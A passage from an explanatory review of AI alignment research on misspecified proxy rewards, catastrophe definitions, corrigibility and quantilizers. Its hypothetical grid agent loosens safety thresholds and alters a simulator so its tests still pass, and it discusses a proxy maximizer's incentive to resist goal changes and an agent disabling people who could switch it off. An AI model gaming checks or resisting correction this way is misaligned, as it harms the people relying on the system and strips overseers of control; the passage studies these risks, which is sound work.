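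A simplified case shows where the multiplication comes from. Suppose that 1% of outcomes are safe and that all outcomes are divided at random into a million groups. Only one group will be attainable, and the designer doesn't know which. The agent will take the outcome with the highest proxy reward in that group. For that outcome to be safe half the time, the proxy must carry an average of at least 2.3 bits of information about each group. The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so information about one group doesn't help predict the others, and the total comes to at least 2.3 million bits.

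For a coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that a sufficient list of alternatives might contain millions or billions of outcomes. But the theorem's bound is on the bits needed to pick out a safe outcome, not to describe it in full. If one outcome in a million is safe, picking one out takes about 20 bits, however long its description. The requirement reaches a terabyte only if about one outcome in 2 to the power of 8 trillion is safe. Safe outcomes could be that rare among all conceivable logs, since nearly all of those would be gibberish, but a designer could rule out gibberish with a short rule. The bound may still be very large, but this example does not establish how large.

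### Why competence is the danger

In this model, an agent without knowledge is safe because catastrophic outcomes are hard to reach by accident. Marklund and colleagues describe a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. If it acts at random, it is unlikely even to get a code change accepted. Suppose instead that it is highly capable and its proxy rewards few outages and good results in periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. Both changes raise the proxy reward, and together they create a serious risk of a major blackout.

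The designers could forbid either change if they thought of it. The argument is that they cannot list every such change in advance, and that a more capable agent can find and carry out more of them.

More data would have fixed the estimate for action C, but the grid agent already predicts the effects of its actions perfectly. Only its goal is wrong, so learning more about the world makes it more dangerous.

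### Defining catastrophe by what people would lose

In November, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, replaced both reference values. The baseline value is what happens if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value is the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. Formally, its probability distribution is the one with the shortest computer program among those independent of the true reward. For a number η between 0 and 1, performance is η-catastrophic if it is at most

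η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value.

When η = 0, any outcome no better than not deploying the agent counts as a catastrophe. When η = 1, an outcome counts only if the agent has undone everything that made the world better than an arbitrary one.

In the grid-world example, people have already moved the state of the world toward a place they like and would keep doing so. The baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so performance of 3.9 or less is 0.5-catastrophic. A more intuitive example is a player of the video game Minecraft who has spent a long time building a city. A random arrangement of blocks would almost certainly contain no city, and losing the city is the catastrophe. That loss is still much better than the worst case, which for a player with a phobia might be a city of giant spiders. Comparing an agent with the worst case would measure malice, but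 the usual concern is an agent that does damage while pursuing something else.

The new definition also separates catastrophe from ordinary regret, since an agent can fall far short of the best policy and still improve on the baseline. However, because the definition applies to averages, a certain loss of a tenth of the gap between the two values counts the same as a 10% chance of losing all of it, although many people would consider the second far worse.

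The November paper calls the earlier approach "problematic" because it depends on what an agent with an unrelated goal would achieve, which is not obvious. The theorem is largely unaffected. When rewards are independent and have the same distribution, any outcome chosen without information about them has the same average value, so the primordial and orthogonal values are equal.

### Does the agent have to maximize exactly?

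The March theorem is about an agent that knows its environment perfectly and finds the exact maximum, but real systems do neither. Developers usually stop training early and then freeze the network. Marklund and colleagues concede that such a system is not explicitly optimizing an objective when people use it. Turner's objection, that an intelligent agent doesn't have to search for the highest-rated plan, also applies.

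They can reply that a frozen system may behave as if it were optimizing, and that a catastrophe doesn't always require an exact maximum. In the railway example, suppose the four settings start out equally likely and the agent multiplies the probability of each by exp(10 × its proxy value). It then causes the crash 70% of the time, and the average human value falls from 0.5 to 0.26. But the result depends on how rare the bad setting is. With 20 switches and a proxy value of 0.9 for every setting except the bad one, the same agent would crash the trains fewer than three times in a million. The 10 in the exponent would have to be about 139 for a crash to happen half the time.

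*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) analyzes when agents tend to seek power, covering both exact maximizers and agents that sample from their better options. This suggests that making an agent maximize less strictly does not by itself remove every dangerous tendency, though how much it helps depends on how far the maximization is relaxed.

### Does the objective have to be fixed?

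People can also change an objective when they see it going wrong. The theorem does not cover a proxy that improves as the agent acts, and Marklund and colleagues name improving the proxy in this way as a promising remedy. The designer could give feedback on the agent's actions, and the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell used their model to work out when such updates help. If the system might destroy a large amount of an omitted feature for a tiny gain, the only plan with a guarantee is to switch it off at once. The result is better if the system never wastes resources and changes the world slowly compared with how often people update the proxy. Then, if each new proxy contains the features that currently add the most true value per unit of resources, the world keeps improving until the most valuable features all add the same value per unit. If the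 system can also hold every omitted feature constant, it can reach the best possible state. In the example with x and y, holding y constant would stop the agent before it did any harm.

All this requires the system to let people change its goal. Cross and colleagues point out that a maximizer of the current proxy has an incentive to prevent such changes. Feedback also comes too late if the first mistake is irreversible.

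An objective could also judge actions instead of outcomes, as when an agent is trained to imitate human drivers. A reward model that scores the text of an answer comes close to this, since it does not score what happens after someone reads the answer. The March paper's claim to cover any objective from today's industrial methods is therefore too broad. The paper responds that judging only actions gives up much of the benefit. A designer can reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to do it, but would need that knowledge to score each step toward a cure.

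### Are most optimized outcomes bad?

The theorem depends most on the assumption that rewards are independent across outcomes, but people's preferences are not independent. Someone who objects to one outcome in which everyone dies objects to every such outcome, so a single statement of that preference covers an immense number of outcomes.

Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem in which outcomes fall into known groups with a single reward for each group. The bound is the same, except that it uses the attainability of whole groups. They argue that this changes little, because similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. If either all outcomes in a group are attainable or none are, the multiplier stays at a million. But if a group has 10 million outcomes, each with an independent one in a million chance of being attainable, then at least one almost certainly is, and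 the required information drops from 2.3 million bits to 2.3. The theorem doesn't determine where real cases fall between these two extremes.

*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) proposes training a system on some proxies for what people want and testing it on proxies it has never seen. Success on the unseen proxies would be evidence that information about some outcomes carries over to others, at least within the range of the tests.

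Another assumption is that knowing which outcomes are attainable gives no information about which ones are good. The November paper gives reasons to doubt this: people have shaped the world to suit them, and evolution has shaped people to suit the world, which is why there is oxygen to breathe. A very simple goal, such as switching off and staying off, might then keep things about as good as they are. If so, the primordial value would be roughly as high as the contemporary value, and the theorem would be uninformative. The authors could answer that a superintelligent agent might disable anyone able to switch it back on, but they gave up the earlier definition because of questions like whether an agent would do this.

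Small, systematic errors in a sensible goal may be a more realistic concern than arbitrary goals. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) studies a proxy that rewards a useful step toward a goal as well as the goal itself. Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 100 but is followed by about 1,000 unrewarded steps, an average of 0.1 per step. If the proxy mistakenly gives 5 per step for waiting at the intermediate state, the best policy under the proxy is to wait there forever. A modest error can thus remove all the true reward. An agent that only waits is useless, but it isn't catastrophic unless its waiting takes something away from people. An agent that stockpiled money or computing power would be worse.

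### Constraining capability

If competence is the danger, limiting it should help. The March paper's third theorem, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law, concerns an agent that starts with the best uninformed policies, all equally likely, and applies the exp(βU) rule, where U is a policy's expected proxy reward. For any positive amount of information, there is some proxy containing no more than that amount, and some β above zero, for which the agent beats the contemporary value. The only requirement is that the starting policies sometimes differ in true value.

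The proof uses a proxy that adds independent noise to a small multiple of the true reward. As β increases from zero, the true value initially rises at a rate equal to that multiple times the average variance of true value among the starting policies. This rate is positive, so a little optimization helps.

The theorem is weaker than its name suggests, because it doesn't show how much to optimize or that any particular proxy will help, and the gain could be tiny. In Wahi's example, the proxy overrates a common, worthless output, and optimizing for it made results worse from the start, so the right amount of optimization for that proxy was zero.

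### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a limit with a guarantee. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, gives the example of an agent told to win money on the stock market that doesn't care whether it causes a crash. Her alternative, the quantilizer, works as follows:

1. Choose a base policy that people trust, such as the behavior of human demonstrators.
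2. Rank its possible actions by the proxy.
3. Keep the top fraction q, measured by the base policy's probabilities.
4. Pick an action at random from that fraction, in proportion to those probabilities.

When q = 1, this is the base policy, and as q approaches zero, it becomes a greedy choice among the actions the base policy might take. In the three-action example, the ranking is C, B, A.

| Fraction q | Chance of C | Average true value |
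|---|---|---|
| 100% (base policy) | 0.1% | 10.89 |
| 50% | 0.2% | 11.78 |
| 10% | 1% | 10.88 |
| 1% | 10% | 0.80 |
| 0.1% (fully greedy) | 100% | −100 |

Discarding the worse-looking half of the base policy's choices removes A and improves the average. Discarding more only makes C more likely, and a quantilizer that keeps less than about 10% of the choices does worse than the base policy.

The guarantee follows from the fact that step 4 makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was. If h(a) is the harm that action a does, and harm is never negative, then

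average harm under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × average harm under the base policy.

The quantilizer's guarantee doesn't require knowing which actions are harmful. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) supposes that the proxy ignores only costs, never benefits, and that these hidden costs average k under the base policy. The quantilizer's average true value is then at least its average proxy score minus k/q. In the example, k is 0.001 × 113 = 0.113. With q = 50%, the average proxy score is 12.002, so the guarantee is 12.002 − 0.226 = 11.776, which equals the agent's actual average true value. Taylor also proved that no other method has a better guarantee in this setting, for a given limit on how much more likely any action can become than under the base policy.

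*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) proves a related result for an agent that sometimes observes false rewards. The agent picks a state at random from those whose observed reward meets a threshold, and stays there. If 1,000 states appear to be worth at least 0.9 but 10 of them are worth nothing, the agent gets at least 0.891 on average. An agent that instead chose the state with the highest observed reward could get nothing, because that reward may be false.

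### Where the guarantee fails

The bound is a multiple of the base policy's average harm, so it offers little protection when the base policy is itself harmful. If C were worth −1 million instead of −100, the base policy would lose about 1,000 per choice on average, and a quantilizer with q = 50% would lose about 2,000.

Quantilization also fails if the proxy can miss large benefits as well as large costs. Suppose one base action in 1,000 has a hidden benefit of a million and another one in 1,000 has a hidden cost of a million. These cancel out, so the base policy looks harmless on average. If the proxy ranks the costly action in the top half and the beneficial one in the bottom half, a quantilizer with q = 50% loses 2,000 on average. Carey proves that when hidden effects can be arbitrarily large in both directions, only exact imitation of the base policy has any guarantee. This is a serious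 limitation in the wider world, where even ordinary actions can have large and unpredictable consequences.

Repeated choices weaken the guarantee further. If an agent applies the method separately at each of ten steps with q = 50%, a harmful sequence can become up to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely. Ranking whole policies instead of single steps keeps the factor at 2, but the designer then needs a base policy over complete plans.

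In practice, the agent must also learn the base policy from examples. Carey tested quantilizers that did this on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed proxies: driving a car up a hill, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing video pinball. On all three tasks, the quantilizers did better than agents trained to maximize the proxy. The q = 1% quantilizer also did substantially better than plain imitation on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball, so these results are better evidence about how well the networks copied the selected examples than about the theorem.

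Quantilizers work well against the kind of danger that Marklund and colleagues describe, where causing a disaster takes skill and a base policy almost never does it. If the base policy has a one-in-a-trillion chance of disaster, a quantilizer with q = 0.1% has at most a one-in-a-billion chance. But the same limit applies to outcomes people want. If the base policy would find a cure for a disease once in a trillion attempts, the quantilizer would find it at most once in a billion.
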